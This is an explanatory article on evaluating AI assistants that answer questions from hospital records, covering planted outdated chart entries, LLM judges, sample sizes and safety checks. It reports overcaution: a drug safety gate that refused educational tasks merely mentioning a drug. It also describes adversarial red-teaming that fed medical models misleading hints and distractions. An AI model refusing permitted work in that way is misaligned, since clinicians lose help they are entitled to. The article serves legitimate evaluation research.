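Before clinicians rely on an assistant, a hospital has to test it on records like Mrs Doyle's to find out how it handles them. Published evaluations are little help because they concentrate on accuracy and often leave out robustness, meaning whether answers hold up when the input changes, as a systematic review led by Matsuoka (2026) found. Most questions about most charts are easy, so an assistant can have high average accuracy and still answer wrongly whenever somebody has left an old prescription open.

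### Who knows the right answer

A test case needs a record, a question and a correct answer. The correct answer is usually the hardest part to get.

Real charts contain the copied entries and gaps that ordinary care produces, but they show only what clinicians wrote down. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) point out in *Synthetic Hospital* that when a model's answer conflicts with a chart, it can be hard to tell whether the model reasoned badly or the chart was incomplete. A tester who reads Mrs Doyle's chart can't be sure whether she has atrial fibrillation either.

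Experts can answer questions from a patient's chart, but they are not fully consistent. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), an oncologist answered 1,927 questions about the records of breast clinic patients, then answered them again two months later without seeing the first answers. The two answers differed for 242 questions (12.6%). The team dropped those questions, which makes the answer key more reliable but probably also removes many cases where the record was unclear.

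With a synthetic record, the tester decides the facts first and builds the record around them, so the tester knows the right answer. But the record contains only the kinds of problems they thought to include.

One compromise is to plant an error in a real chart. The tester may not know everything about the patient, but does know that the planted entry is false or outdated and should not change the advice. The entry has to look natural, unlike the billing-code titles that Liu and colleagues inserted into hospital notes.

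Removing a fact from a clinical note is harder than adding one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove every trace of one known fact from individual clinical notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place within a single note. Complete removal would presumably fail more often in a record with years of copied text.

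### A paired test, step by step

Suppose a test patient has atrial fibrillation, confirmed by a heart tracing, and switched from warfarin to apixaban in 2023. A note records the switch, and the warfarin entry is closed. The tester asks the assistant, "Which anticoagulant should this patient take?"

1. Two clinicians read the chart, without seeing any AI output, and agree that the answer is apixaban.
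2. The tester copies the chart and changes one thing, the status of the warfarin entry, from "stopped" to "active". The note about the switch stays.
3. A clinician reads the altered chart to confirm that it still has one right answer and looks like something a hospital might produce.
4. The tester asks the assistant the same question about each chart, in separate sessions. The test uses the whole system, including the software that selects entries for the model.
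5. A grader who doesn't know which chart produced which answer compares the advice, including the drug, the dose and any recommended action.

When two copies of a patient's chart differ only in one entry planted by the tester, that entry should explain any consistent difference in the model's advice. Models can also answer differently when given the same chart, so the tester should ask about the original chart twice. If the advice changes in 18 of 200 pairs with a planted entry and in 6 of 200 repeats, the planted entries account for roughly 12 changes, or 6% of the pairs.

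This test alone would be too easy, because an assistant could do well by always choosing the newest entry or by ignoring changes to the medication list. The tester therefore needs more versions of the same chart, including one in which the answer should change.

| Version of the chart | Right answer | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Apixaban | The assistant can't do the basic task |
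| Old warfarin entry reopened | Apixaban, with a warning that warfarin is still listed | It relies on the list and overlooks the note |
| Last week's note contains an old copied line, "on warfarin" | Apixaban, with a warning about the line | It relies on whatever has the newest date |
| Old prescription for a skin cream added | Apixaban | Irrelevant text affects its advice |
| New entries record a mechanical heart valve and a switch back to warfarin | Warfarin | It overlooks real changes |
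| Warfarin reopened and every mention of the switch removed | The record doesn't settle it, so ask the patient and the prescriber | It guesses |

A mechanical valve is a good choice for the fifth version because patients with one need warfarin, and apixaban is unsafe for them. *MedEinst* contains similar cases. In one pair, a long description of symptoms and the family history stay the same, but one item in the patient's own history changes from a collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein.

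Irrelevant entries, such as the one for skin cream, can affect a diagnosis indirectly. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) tested this by removing a field, marking it as unspecified or reversing it. In cases of inguinal hernia, removing irrelevant fields about a rash could move a model away from skin and allergy diagnoses and back towards the hernia, because the rash had made a competing diagnosis look more likely. The grader should therefore record which wrong answer the assistant gave, as well as marking it wrong.

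### What recent tests contain

*Synthetic Hospital* (September 2026) has 1,268 invented patients with 5,602 visits, built from public exam questions for medical students. Software set each patient's diagnoses and findings before a language model wrote the story connecting them, so most of the answer key doesn't depend on the model's text. Ten physicians each looked at five of these records and five real ones in the same format. They correctly distinguished invented records from real ones 53% of the time, which is close to chance, although ten records are a small sample.

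Park and colleagues tested ten models. The best had a severity-weighted F1 score of 0.73 for reconstructing a patient's diagnoses. Seven physicians averaged 0.66 on a subset of 13 patients, with individual scores from 0.21 to 0.89. No model scored above 0.55 for summarising a whole chart.

The benchmark does not deliberately include contradictions, missing data or documentation errors. Its scoring also would not penalize a model for repeating Mrs Doyle's atrial fibrillation diagnosis, because a diagnosis that is in the chart but not in the answer key neither gains nor loses points. The answer key covers the patient's whole history. For one patient it lists three acute illnesses over sixteen months, starting with a perforated appendix, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell which of them are over.

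In the same study, GPT 5.3 scored 0.71 for diagnoses and 0.34 for summaries when it received the relevant parts of the chart directly. When it had to search the record with tools, its diagnosis score rose to 0.84 and its summary score fell to 0.14. A model's published score may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs in a particular hospital's software.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, May 2026) uses real Stanford records in which the team altered dates, demographic details and some values to protect privacy. Its 100 tasks come from cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice. An agent has to search the record, decide what to do, place orders and write a plan. Each task takes 27 tool calls on average. The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of that task's checkpoints.

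The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 made reasoning errors, they usually left out a required detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan, and rarely reached a wrong conclusion. But some errors did contradict the chart. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug when the record listed pantoprazole.

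These charts keep the irregularities of real data, but the benchmark does not deliberately add outdated or conflicting entries, so its scores can't show how often such entries caused a failure.

In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) deliberately included conflicting information. They gave seven models 240 short cases, each in a clean and an altered version. In one group of 40 cases, the altered version had the patient contradict the objective findings, for example by denying any alcohol use when blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol.

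GPT-5 reversed 27.3% of the judgements it got right in the clean version, and DeepSeek reversed 5.9%. These percentages represent only nine reversals and about two, so the gap is uncertain. The conflicts are between what a patient says and a test result, rather than between an old entry and a new one. A model that learned to give less weight to what patients say might do better on this test but worse at medication reconciliation, where the patient is often the best source.

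A low reversal rate can also be misleading. A compressed version of a Qwen model reversed only 5.3% of its judgements, slightly fewer than DeepSeek, but it extracted very little of the relevant information from the altered cases. Shen and colleagues conclude that it looked stable because it hardly responded to its input. A test in which the answer should change, like the version with the heart valve, would help identify such a model.

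The fourth test, dynamic red-teaming, is a more aggressive search for failures. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025), AI agents rewrote questions for up to five rounds, stopping if the tested model failed, and used each answer to choose the next change. The changes included distracting stories, misleading hints and physiologically impossible details. Of the exam answers that were right at first, 94% became wrong. On more realistic open-ended questions, the failure rate for the six best models was above 70%.

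Those percentages measure how often an attacker can find a version that makes the model fail, which is very different from how often it fails in ordinary use. If each change had an independent 40% chance of causing an error, at least one of five changes would cause an error in 92% of cases (1 − 0.6⁵). The method would still help identify which kinds of planted entry mislead an assistant. However, the questions were exam items and short health scenarios, with no longitudinal records or outdated entries.

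None of the four evaluations tests whether an old chart entry leads to bad advice, and only the one by Shen and colleagues includes conflicts by design. EHR-ReasonCon contains real conflicts between notes and tables, but it tests whether software detects them, not what treatment the software then recommends.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

An inexpensive way to grade an answer is to have software compare its wording with a reference answer. *Testing and evaluation of generative large language models* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 196 studies that used generative models on real patient records and found 35 automatic measures of text quality, none of which correlated strongly with human evaluation.

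Claim-by-claim checking is stricter. A grader splits the answer into separate statements, searches the record for each, and labels it supported, contradicted or absent. The score is the share of supported statements. Suppose an assistant writes this about Mrs Doyle:

- She has atrial fibrillation. (Supported by the problem list.)
- She takes warfarin. (Supported by the medication list.)
- She takes apixaban. (Supported by the medication list.)

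The answer scores 100%, even though its first statement is doubtful and its second is probably outdated. The method only checks whether the record contains each statement, so an accurate quotation of an outdated entry always passes. To catch the error, the grader has to check whether each statement is true of the patient today and look for evidence for and against it.

In *CliniCIRCA*, the chosen model's timelines scored 5.00 out of 5 for preserving the meaning of the notes, but almost all of them contained errors about time. The meaning score ignored the date labels by design, so an evaluation that reported only that score would have missed almost all of the errors.

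### What LLM judges overlook

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A judge can be reliable on average and still miss a whole class of errors.

*CliniCIRCA* (September 2026) compared a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human reviewers on 15,891 dated events. The judge and the humans found similar numbers of errors about time (602 and 608), but often different ones. The judge missed 169 of 175 errors of one type, mostly old medicines wrongly dated to the admission. Many of the errors that only the judge reported were about how precise a date range should be.

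Overall agreement can hide this problem because only 4% of the events contained an error. A judge that never reported an error would still have agreed with the humans on 96% of events. The actual judge was too strict when it graded summaries, and human reviewers upheld only 39 of the 262 errors it reported.

Omissions are another weak point. Fox and colleagues (August 2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. The error was a missing fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the rest. The judges also received the consultation transcript.

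The main measure was how often a judge gave the flawed copy a lower score than the correct note, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. Eight basic judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. In practice, a judge sees one note at a time, without the correct version. Under that condition, the best of the designs that gave numerical scores caught 8.3% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.5% of correct ones.

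Rewording the instructions or asking the judge eight times made little difference, but it did help to have the judge first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one was in the note. A version with several steps caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct notes. A version that did everything in one prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions missed most omissions and had trouble when the missing fact was mentioned again elsewhere in the note.

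The basic judges ran with reasoning switched off and a short limit on their answers, so they might do better with stronger settings. A design using a judge from another model family, whose reasoning could not be switched off, caught about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms. The lead author works for a company that sells AI evaluation, though the study also reports poor results for the judge that the company uses.

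A record assistant might dangerously omit the heart monitoring result that showed no atrial fibrillation. A judge given a general instruction such as "check whether anything important is missing" would probably not notice. In a paired test, the tester already knows which fact matters and can ask the judge a closed question, such as "Does the answer say that warfarin is still listed as active although a note records that it was stopped?" Fox and colleagues' results suggest that judges handle this kind of question better, but the study didn't cover answers from long patient records.

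An ordinary program can do some checks without an LLM judge. On the PhysicianBench website, Liu and colleagues show a task about a patient whose adrenal glands produce too little hormone. A program checks whether the agent ordered a referral to a heart specialist, while an LLM judge assesses the proposed change in dose. A program could also check whether an answer names warfarin or apixaban, if the assistant gives its recommendation in a fixed format.

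### Asking the same question in other words

Clinicians will phrase their questions differently from the testers, so Saukkoriipi and colleagues asked each of their 1,664 final questions in two wordings with the same meaning. The questions concerned 183 patients, whose records covered a median of 14 years, and the models received each record in full.

The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, was right 95.3% of the time and gave the same answer to both wordings of a question in 97.3% of cases. In 16 cases (about 1%), one wording produced a correct answer and the other an error that could have affected the patient's care. That rate is low, but a clinician who asks only once can't tell that the answer changes with the wording.

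The prompt included a list of possible answers, which probably made the model more consistent than it would be with open questions. The test also can't detect an error that appears with both wordings. If an assistant wrongly says both times that Mrs Doyle has atrial fibrillation, its answers count as perfectly consistent.

The average hides large differences between questions. Accuracy on whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across the models. A model has to put events in order to answer this question, and it has to do the same to handle an outdated entry. A hospital should therefore look at the results for each type of question separately.

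### Grading the harm

An error rate counts a wrong year and a wrong drug equally. To distinguish minor errors from serious ones, the Finnish team had the oncologist review all 78 of the best model's answers that an automatic grader had marked as wrong. Without seeing the answer key, the oncologist judged that 15 of the answers were right, 15 had errors unlikely to affect care, and 48 (2.9% of all answers) had clinically significant errors.

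The same oncologist had written the answer key, so a misreading of a chart could have affected both the key and the review. Nobody reviewed the answers that the automatic grader had passed, so the true rate may be higher.

A finer scale would help to separate minor errors from dangerous ones. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, an emergency physician scored each error in GPT-4's summaries from 0 to 7 for the harm it could cause. A score of 0 means no potential for harm, 2 means possible extra treatment, 4 possible permanent harm, and 7 possible death. Only one physician scored the errors, and another might have scored some differently.

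*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025) describes CREOLA, a framework for classifying errors, grading their harm, and comparing successive versions of a system. Most of CREOLA's developers work at Tortus AI, a London company. Comparing versions by harm is useful because a new prompt could halve the number of errors but make the system worse by removing only trivial errors and introducing a few dangerous ones.

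Graders should write down the right advice before they see the assistant's. In the NHS medication study, the clinician saw the system's output first and agreed with it more often than reruns of the system would predict.

### How many cases are enough

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

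(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an assistant completes 300 test cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. On the 80,465 tasks that Scout handled at Duke, that rate would mean about 800 failures. A hospital would need 3,000 cases without a failure to lower the upper bound to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%.

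Small tests give little information about an assistant's error rate. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, GPT-5.4 Thinking made no factual errors in 24 answers. This is a good result, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

The rule also requires independent cases. Ten questions about each of 30 patients don't count as 300 independent cases, because one confusing chart can cause several wrong answers. A standard adjustment divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per patient and ρ measures how similar one patient's results are, from 0 to 1. With ten questions per patient and an assumed ρ of 0.2, 300 answers count as about 300/2.8, or 107, independent cases, and the bound rises from 1% to 2.8%.

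Repeating the same case shows how stable an assistant is, but it is no substitute for testing on new patients. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 46.3% chance of success on every attempt at every PhysicianBench task, it would have completed about 10% of the tasks three times in a row. It completed 28%, because it tended to succeed on the same tasks each time.

The bound applies only to cases like the ones in the test. If none of the 300 charts contains an outdated entry, a perfect result is not evidence that the assistant handles outdated entries correctly.

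### A minimum test plan

This plan combines ideas from the studies above, none of which tested it as a whole. The numbers are a reasonable starting point for one hospital and one type of question, such as which medicine a patient should take.

1. Before testing, write down which failures would block deployment and the highest acceptable rate for each. An example is recommending a drug that a note says was stopped because it harmed the patient.
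2. Choose 300 different patients from the hospital's own records, including plenty with long and messy charts, and write one question for each. Two clinicians answer it independently before they see any AI output. If they disagree, a third decides whether one of them misread the chart or the record really is unclear. Unclear cases stay in the test, with "the record does not settle this" as the right answer.
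3. Make four versions of each chart: the original, one with a planted outdated or conflicting entry, one with a harmless extra entry, and one with a real change that should alter the advice. Use six kinds of planted entry, with 50 patients for each. They could include a stopped medicine still marked active, a suspicion listed as a diagnosis, and an old line copied into a new note.
4. Ask about every version in two wordings, then repeat the first wording once for the original chart. This produces 2,700 answers. Use the complete system, with the same search settings and instructions that clinicians will have.
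5. Let a program check drug names and doses, and give an LLM judge closed questions about the planted entry. Clinicians who don't know which version they are reading then review every answer that either check has flagged. They also review one randomly chosen answer per patient from those that passed, to estimate how much the automatic checks miss.
6. Have two clinicians grade the potential harm of each confirmed error.
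7. Report the failures for each kind of planted entry, with upper bounds. A clean result for all 300 patients gives a bound of 1% overall but only 6% for each kind, since each has 50 patients. If the developer changes the system to fix a failure, test it again on new patients, because the developer may have tuned it to the old cases.

Most of the cost of testing is clinicians' time. If reading a chart takes 20 minutes, as it does for emergency physicians at the Brussels hospital, two clinicians who each read 300 charts need 200 hours in total, before anyone grades an answer. Privacy rules make it hard for hospitals to share the charts, but hospitals could share the instructions for planting entries and the questions for the judge.

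## Automatic checks for conflicts and unsafe advice

Software can check a record for conflicts before the model answers, or check the advice before the clinician reads it. Neither check helps much if it uses the same wrong entry as the model. A drug-interaction rule that uses Mrs Doyle's medication list will warn about warfarin whether or not she still takes it.

### Comparing the patient's account with the record

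Schwethelm and colleagues cite a study of patients who entered hospital on four or more regular medicines. More than half had at least one unintended difference between the medicines they took at home and those the hospital ordered. Nearly 40% of those differences could have caused moderate to severe harm.

In April 2026, a team at Verily Health described a way to look for such differences during ordinary conversation. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* adds a checking layer to a wellness-coaching chatbot. The system keeps what the patient says separate from a short, read-only summary of the FHIR record, so a casual remark can't overwrite a medical entry.

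1. A language model extracts new or changed facts from each message, such as "stopped taking warfarin".
2. The model compares each fact with the record summary and labels it an agreement, a contradiction, a gap (the record lacks something clinically important) or clinically irrelevant.
3. For contradictions and gaps, it grades the clinical significance as low, medium or high. It separately flags any immediate danger and cites the record entries involved.

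The prompt instructs the model to give less weight to a two-year-old medication list, but not to an old allergy entry. This avoids the problem of discounting every kind of entry for age in the same way.

The team tested the design by mixing 243 invented conversations, each with a planted discrepancy, into 432 real coaching sessions from 26 patients. GPT-4o detected 84.4% of the discrepancies when it received the correct facts, but only 70.8% when it had to extract them from the conversation first. In one kind of failure, the extraction step merged a remark about taking a medicine into a general note on lifestyle and lost the drug's name. The newer GPT-5.4 detected fewer discrepancies, 73.3% with the correct facts and 56.4% with extraction, because it chose "agreement" or "irrelevant" more often.

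The significance grades look unusable. They were exactly right in 28.0% of the scenarios, or about a third of those in which the model detected anything, which is no better than random guessing among three grades. The paper also reports that 81.5% were within one grade, but always answering "medium" would put 100% within one grade. A language model wrote the reference grades, so some of the errors may be in those. Still, a hospital shouldn't use such grades to decide which warnings to hide.

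In the real sessions, 16.6% of the 1,124 results were gaps and none were contradictions. But the patients' records were computer-generated, so these figures don't measure how often a real patient's account differs from their record.

The design also compares only the patient's statements with the record. It would not compare Mrs Doyle's diagnosis with her heart monitoring report, because both are in the record. EHR-Inspector, a program that checks notes against coded tables, comes closer to comparing entries within the record, but it discards statements about the past. It may also need adapting to each hospital. Its F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when Kwon and colleagues gave the tables and columns unfamiliar names.

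### Records that keep their corrections

A record could also store corrections in a form that software can follow. *MedBeads* proposes keeping every entry as a permanent object. A correction is a new object linked to the entry it amends or retracts. Software then determines which entries are current. A valid retraction overrides everything else, and an amendment takes effect only with the required clinical sign-off.

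Other links connect related entries, such as a kidney result and a drug whose safety depends on it. If a length limit forces the software to leave entries out of the model's prompt, the software lists them.

So far this is an engineering demonstration. The software converted the records of 1,135 computer-generated patients and could rebuild its links from the stored entries. Those records contained no real chains of corrections, and the study did not test whether the design improves a model's answers.

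For Mrs Doyle, it would help only after somebody retracted the atrial fibrillation diagnosis. The retraction would apply to only one entry, so each copy in later notes would presumably need its own retraction.

*CareGraph* (Ghawate and Patil, 2026) describes a system that also controls what the model may cite. The system links each piece of evidence to its source row and requires every finding or suggestion in the output to cite evidence from an approved list. In a trial on 80 synthetic patients, the model once cited an item that wasn't on the list, and the software stopped that report.

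The links worked well, and software could trace all the evidence it retrieved for 400 synthetic patients back to its source. Their value to the reader is less clear, because none of the 56 reports produced with the final prompt cited evidence from the graph of links, and the system resolves conflicts only in family history. As with claim-by-claim grading, a wrong diagnosis would still pass if it cited the problem list.

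### Drug, allergy and kidney rules

Rule-based checks are older and simpler. The software takes a proposed drug and coded facts about the patient, looks for a matching rule, and returns a pass, a warning or a block. One rule might block amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy. Others warn about interacting drugs or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys.

An ordinary program applies a threshold the same way every time, but language models often don't. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models pairs of cases in which one patient fact decided whether a safety rule applied. On average, the models correctly applied a rule 57.7% of the time, but correctly dropped it only 37.1% of the time when the patient no longer met its condition.

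In one case, the rule was to reduce the dose of tramadol, a painkiller, if a measure of kidney function was below 30. The patient's value was 52. The model noted the value and identified the right answer, then recommended a lower dose anyway. This error was typical, as 85.6% of the responses that wrongly kept a warning included the fact that should have removed it. Models generally applied rules more reliably than they dropped them, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was slightly more reliable at dropping them.

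Rule-based checks can also fail because the relevant rule is missing. A thorough rule base is large. For example, the database behind *RxSafeBench* (2025), a medication-safety test, contains 6,725 contraindications and 28,781 drug interactions.

The patient facts may also be wrong or missing. Jiang and colleagues point out that clinic notes often record changes to medicines that the coded history lacks. A rule that uses only the coded history can therefore miss a new drug and warn about an old one. Using a language model to compile the medicine list may not solve this, because the models that Pator tested tended to omit medicines, and an interaction rule can't warn about a drug missing from its input.

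A false warning can also harm the patient directly. Schwethelm and colleagues note that patients with a recorded penicillin allergy get more antibiotic-resistant infections, partly because doctors give them broader-spectrum antibiotics instead. If the recorded allergy is wrong, an automatic allergy rule contributes to that harm even when it works as designed.

Some systems check the wording of the finished answer. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) scans for banned phrases, such as certain dosage instructions, and replaces an unsafe answer with an alert. Such a filter could block "take both anticoagulants", but wording alone can't show whether "continue apixaban" is right for a particular patient.

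### A safety gate that refused too much

In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe MDIA, a system of cooperating model calls. Before the model drafts its text, a gate compares each drug with the patient's condition, using a short table of dangerous combinations. They tested the system on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's set of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations.

For example, a clinician might ask for a translation of a leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Loperamide is unsafe for diarrhoea with fever, so the gate either blocks the task or adds a warning in the leaflet's language.

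When the developers extended the gate to every kind of task, the system's score fell by 13.8 percentage points. It had begun refusing educational tasks that merely mentioned a drug. They then restricted the gate to documents that direct treatment, such as prescriptions and discharge handouts, and reported a gain of 2.2 points on the full set.

Both figures are uncertain. The large drop came from only 50 cases, where a single score has a standard error of about 7 points. Another change raised the score by 3.4 points on 50 cases but lowered it by 2.5 on all 525. The 2.2-point gain is about the size of the standard error on the full set. The reason given for the drop is still plausible, since a drug's name alone is weak evidence of whether a request is dangerous.

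Limiting the gate to certain tasks would be harder for a record assistant, because the gate would not run if the software classed the question about Mrs Doyle's anticoagulant as a chart search.

### Logic solvers for guidelines that disagree

A patient with several diseases may fall under several guidelines, and the recommendations can conflict even if each makes sense alone. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) looked for such conflicts in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also helps some people with heart or kidney disease.

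Their system uses a language model to turn each recommendation into a condition and an action. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can be true together, then compares the rules in pairs. For example:

- Rule A: if the patient has type 2 diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function, recommend the drug.
- Rule B: if the patient has symptoms of low blood pressure, do not give the drug.

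The actions are opposite, so the solver checks whether one patient could meet both conditions:

condition A ∧ condition B (where ∧ means "and")

Such a patient could exist, so the two rules conflict. The solver doesn't determine which rule should take precedence. In most of the conflicts, as in this one, the two conditions overlapped but neither included the other.

The test set had 226 pairs of rules, 97 of them in conflict. The table shows how well the full system and four language models detected those conflicts.

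| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model plus solver | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The full system used DeepSeek-V3.1 for the translation, so the gap between the first and last rows comes from the method, not a better model. But the comparison favours the solver. Xie and Du built the test set from their own system's output and then had experts correct it, so it probably lacks conflicts that the system never found. The language models are also from 2025, and current ones may do better.

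Translation is the weakest step. An expert who checked 565 translated rules found 80.1% fully correct. More than half of the errors came from lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could lose the condition that the patient has diabetes, and the solver would then apply it to every patient.

The study compared guidelines with each other and used no patient records. To apply the results to one patient, software would have to check which conditions the patient meets, and it would probably use the problem list to check a condition such as "has atrial fibrillation".

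### Mrs Doyle's record in a combined pipeline

Suppose a hospital combines these checks. Before answering the anticoagulant question, the system asks Mrs Doyle what she takes and compares her reply with the record. The model then drafts "Continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation", and the system checks the draft against the drug rules and for guideline conflicts.

Suppose also that she weighs 58 kg, which meets one criterion for a lower apixaban dose. A high enough creatinine result, a sign of poor kidney function, would meet the second. This year's result is high enough, but it came from an outside laboratory and is only in a scanned letter.

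| Error | What could catch it | How it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin is still marked active | She says she stopped it, which contradicts the list. An interaction rule also warns about two anticoagulants. | The extraction step loses the drug's name, and the clinician dismisses the interaction warning |
| The apixaban dose is too high for her kidneys | A kidney rule that reads this year's result | The rule reads last year's result from the coded table and passes the dose |
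| The model later suggests amoxicillin for a chest infection | An allergy rule | The reaction appears only in an old note |
| Suspected atrial fibrillation appears as a diagnosis | None of these checks | Every check accepts the problem list |

The system could wrongly find support for the last error. Doctors have presumably told Mrs Doyle that she has atrial fibrillation, so she will say yes if the system asks her. The software will label this an agreement, although her belief and the problem list both come from the same suspicion in 2019.

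Adding checks helps much less when they share an input. If three independent checks each miss 10% of wrong diagnoses, only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If all three rely on the same problem-list entry, they tend to miss the same cases, and the share that gets past all of them stays close to 10%.

A check has to use different evidence to catch the wrong diagnosis. For each anticoagulant, a rule could find the diagnosis that justifies it and then search for a test result that confirms that diagnosis. In Mrs Doyle's record, the rule would find no such result and might find the monitoring report. A drawback is that it would also flag many sound diagnoses that another hospital had confirmed. None of these studies tested such a rule.

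### False alarms and alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings begin to dismiss them without reading them, a problem called alert fatigue. None of these studies measured how clinicians respond to warnings, but several give an idea of how many false alarms to expect.

Even simple rules produce false alarms, as the prescribing indicators did in the NHS medication study. A small test can hide the problem, as it did with CareGraph's wording rules. On 39 examples written for the test, the rules caught 19 of 20 unsafe statements and raised no false alarms. On 79 reports generated by the system, they removed 56 findings or suggestions, and most of the removals appear to have been mistakes. The rules reacted to phrases such as "start date" or "weight change" near the name of a medicine. The only report they blocked completely had suggested confirming a medicine's dose, frequency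 and start date, which medication reconciliation requires.

Specially trained models do better but still raise many false alarms. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether a prescription was safe for a particular patient, using 5,001 synthetic cases with tidy patient profiles. One of the best, based on Qwen3-14B, caught 96.0% of unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 7.2% of safe ones.

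More than half of the benchmark's prescriptions were unsafe, so false alarms made up a smaller share of the model's warnings than they would in a clinic. If 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions were unsafe, the model would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 71 of the other 980, so nearly four out of five warnings would be false.

False alarms could be more common with real records. When Khosravi and colleagues tested their models on data from real patients, only 27% to 41% of the risk categories that the models flagged matched a known hazard, though the true figures may be higher because the labels were incomplete. The team suggests that the models had learned from simple training profiles to treat extra detail about a patient as a sign of risk. If so, long records could trigger more false alarms because they contain more detail.

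False alarms fell when the model was trained to write out how each part of the patient's profile affected the drug before flagging anything. For Qwen3-14B, this cut false alarms from 13.4% to 7.2%, while the share of unsafe prescriptions it caught barely changed. In a control experiment, supplying a ready-made check in the prompt did not bring the same benefit.

Hospitals can also reduce repeat warnings by correcting the entry that causes them. If Mrs Doyle's clinician dismisses the warning about two anticoagulants without closing the warfarin entry, the warning may return with the next prescription.

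## Clinician review and monitoring in use

Automatic checks miss some conflicts and raise false alarms, so hospitals leave the final check to the clinician. In its training video for ChatEHR, Stanford tells users to verify answers before basing decisions on them, and regulators also rely on human oversight. But a clinician who checks an answer against the record can easily miss that an entry is outdated, because the entry is in the record.

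### What checking an answer involves

Suppose Mrs Doyle's clinician asks what she takes, and the assistant answers "warfarin 5 mg daily" with a link to the medication list. The clinician follows the link and finds warfarin 5 mg daily, marked active. The citation is correct, and the answer is still wrong. Finding the error takes more work:

1. Open the cited entry. This shows only that the assistant did not invent it.
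2. Find out when somebody first made the statement, since the cited note may only have copied it.
3. Look for other entries that disagree. The note that ended the warfarin may be one of hundreds, and the heart monitoring report may not contain the words "atrial fibrillation" at all.
4. If the record leaves doubt, ask Mrs Doyle or the doctor who made the change.

The first step takes seconds. The third is much the same search that the assistant was supposed to save.

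In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Duke's assistant, Scout, by giving 20 clinical staff ten chart tasks each, five with Scout and five with the record alone. Scout displays the passage behind each citation, and the instructions asked participants to verify their work. The typical time per task fell from 9.67 minutes with the record alone to 6.03 with Scout. A clinician could therefore spend about 3.6 more minutes looking for contradicting entries before using Scout took longer than reading the record alone.

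Senior physicians graded the finished work without knowing which tool had produced it. On a scale from 0 to 10, accuracy was about the same with Scout (0.20 points higher, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61), and completeness was 0.84 points higher. This is good evidence that staff can work faster on ordinary charts without doing worse. The trial did not deliberately add outdated entries to the charts, so it provides little evidence about them.

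Gao and colleagues also checked by hand 187 claims that Scout had made about five patients. Six lacked proper support. Two of those were true but badly cited. In the other four, Scout had either put symptoms in the wrong category or cited outdated information that a newer document contradicted. The error with outdated information is the same problem as in Mrs Doyle's case, and Scout made it even though the system was designed around citations.

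### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes two forms. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Mrs Doyle's clinician would make this error by reading the monitoring report but continuing apixaban because the assistant recommends it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt them to. This would happen if the clinician never looked into doubts about the diagnosis because the assistant never mentioned any.

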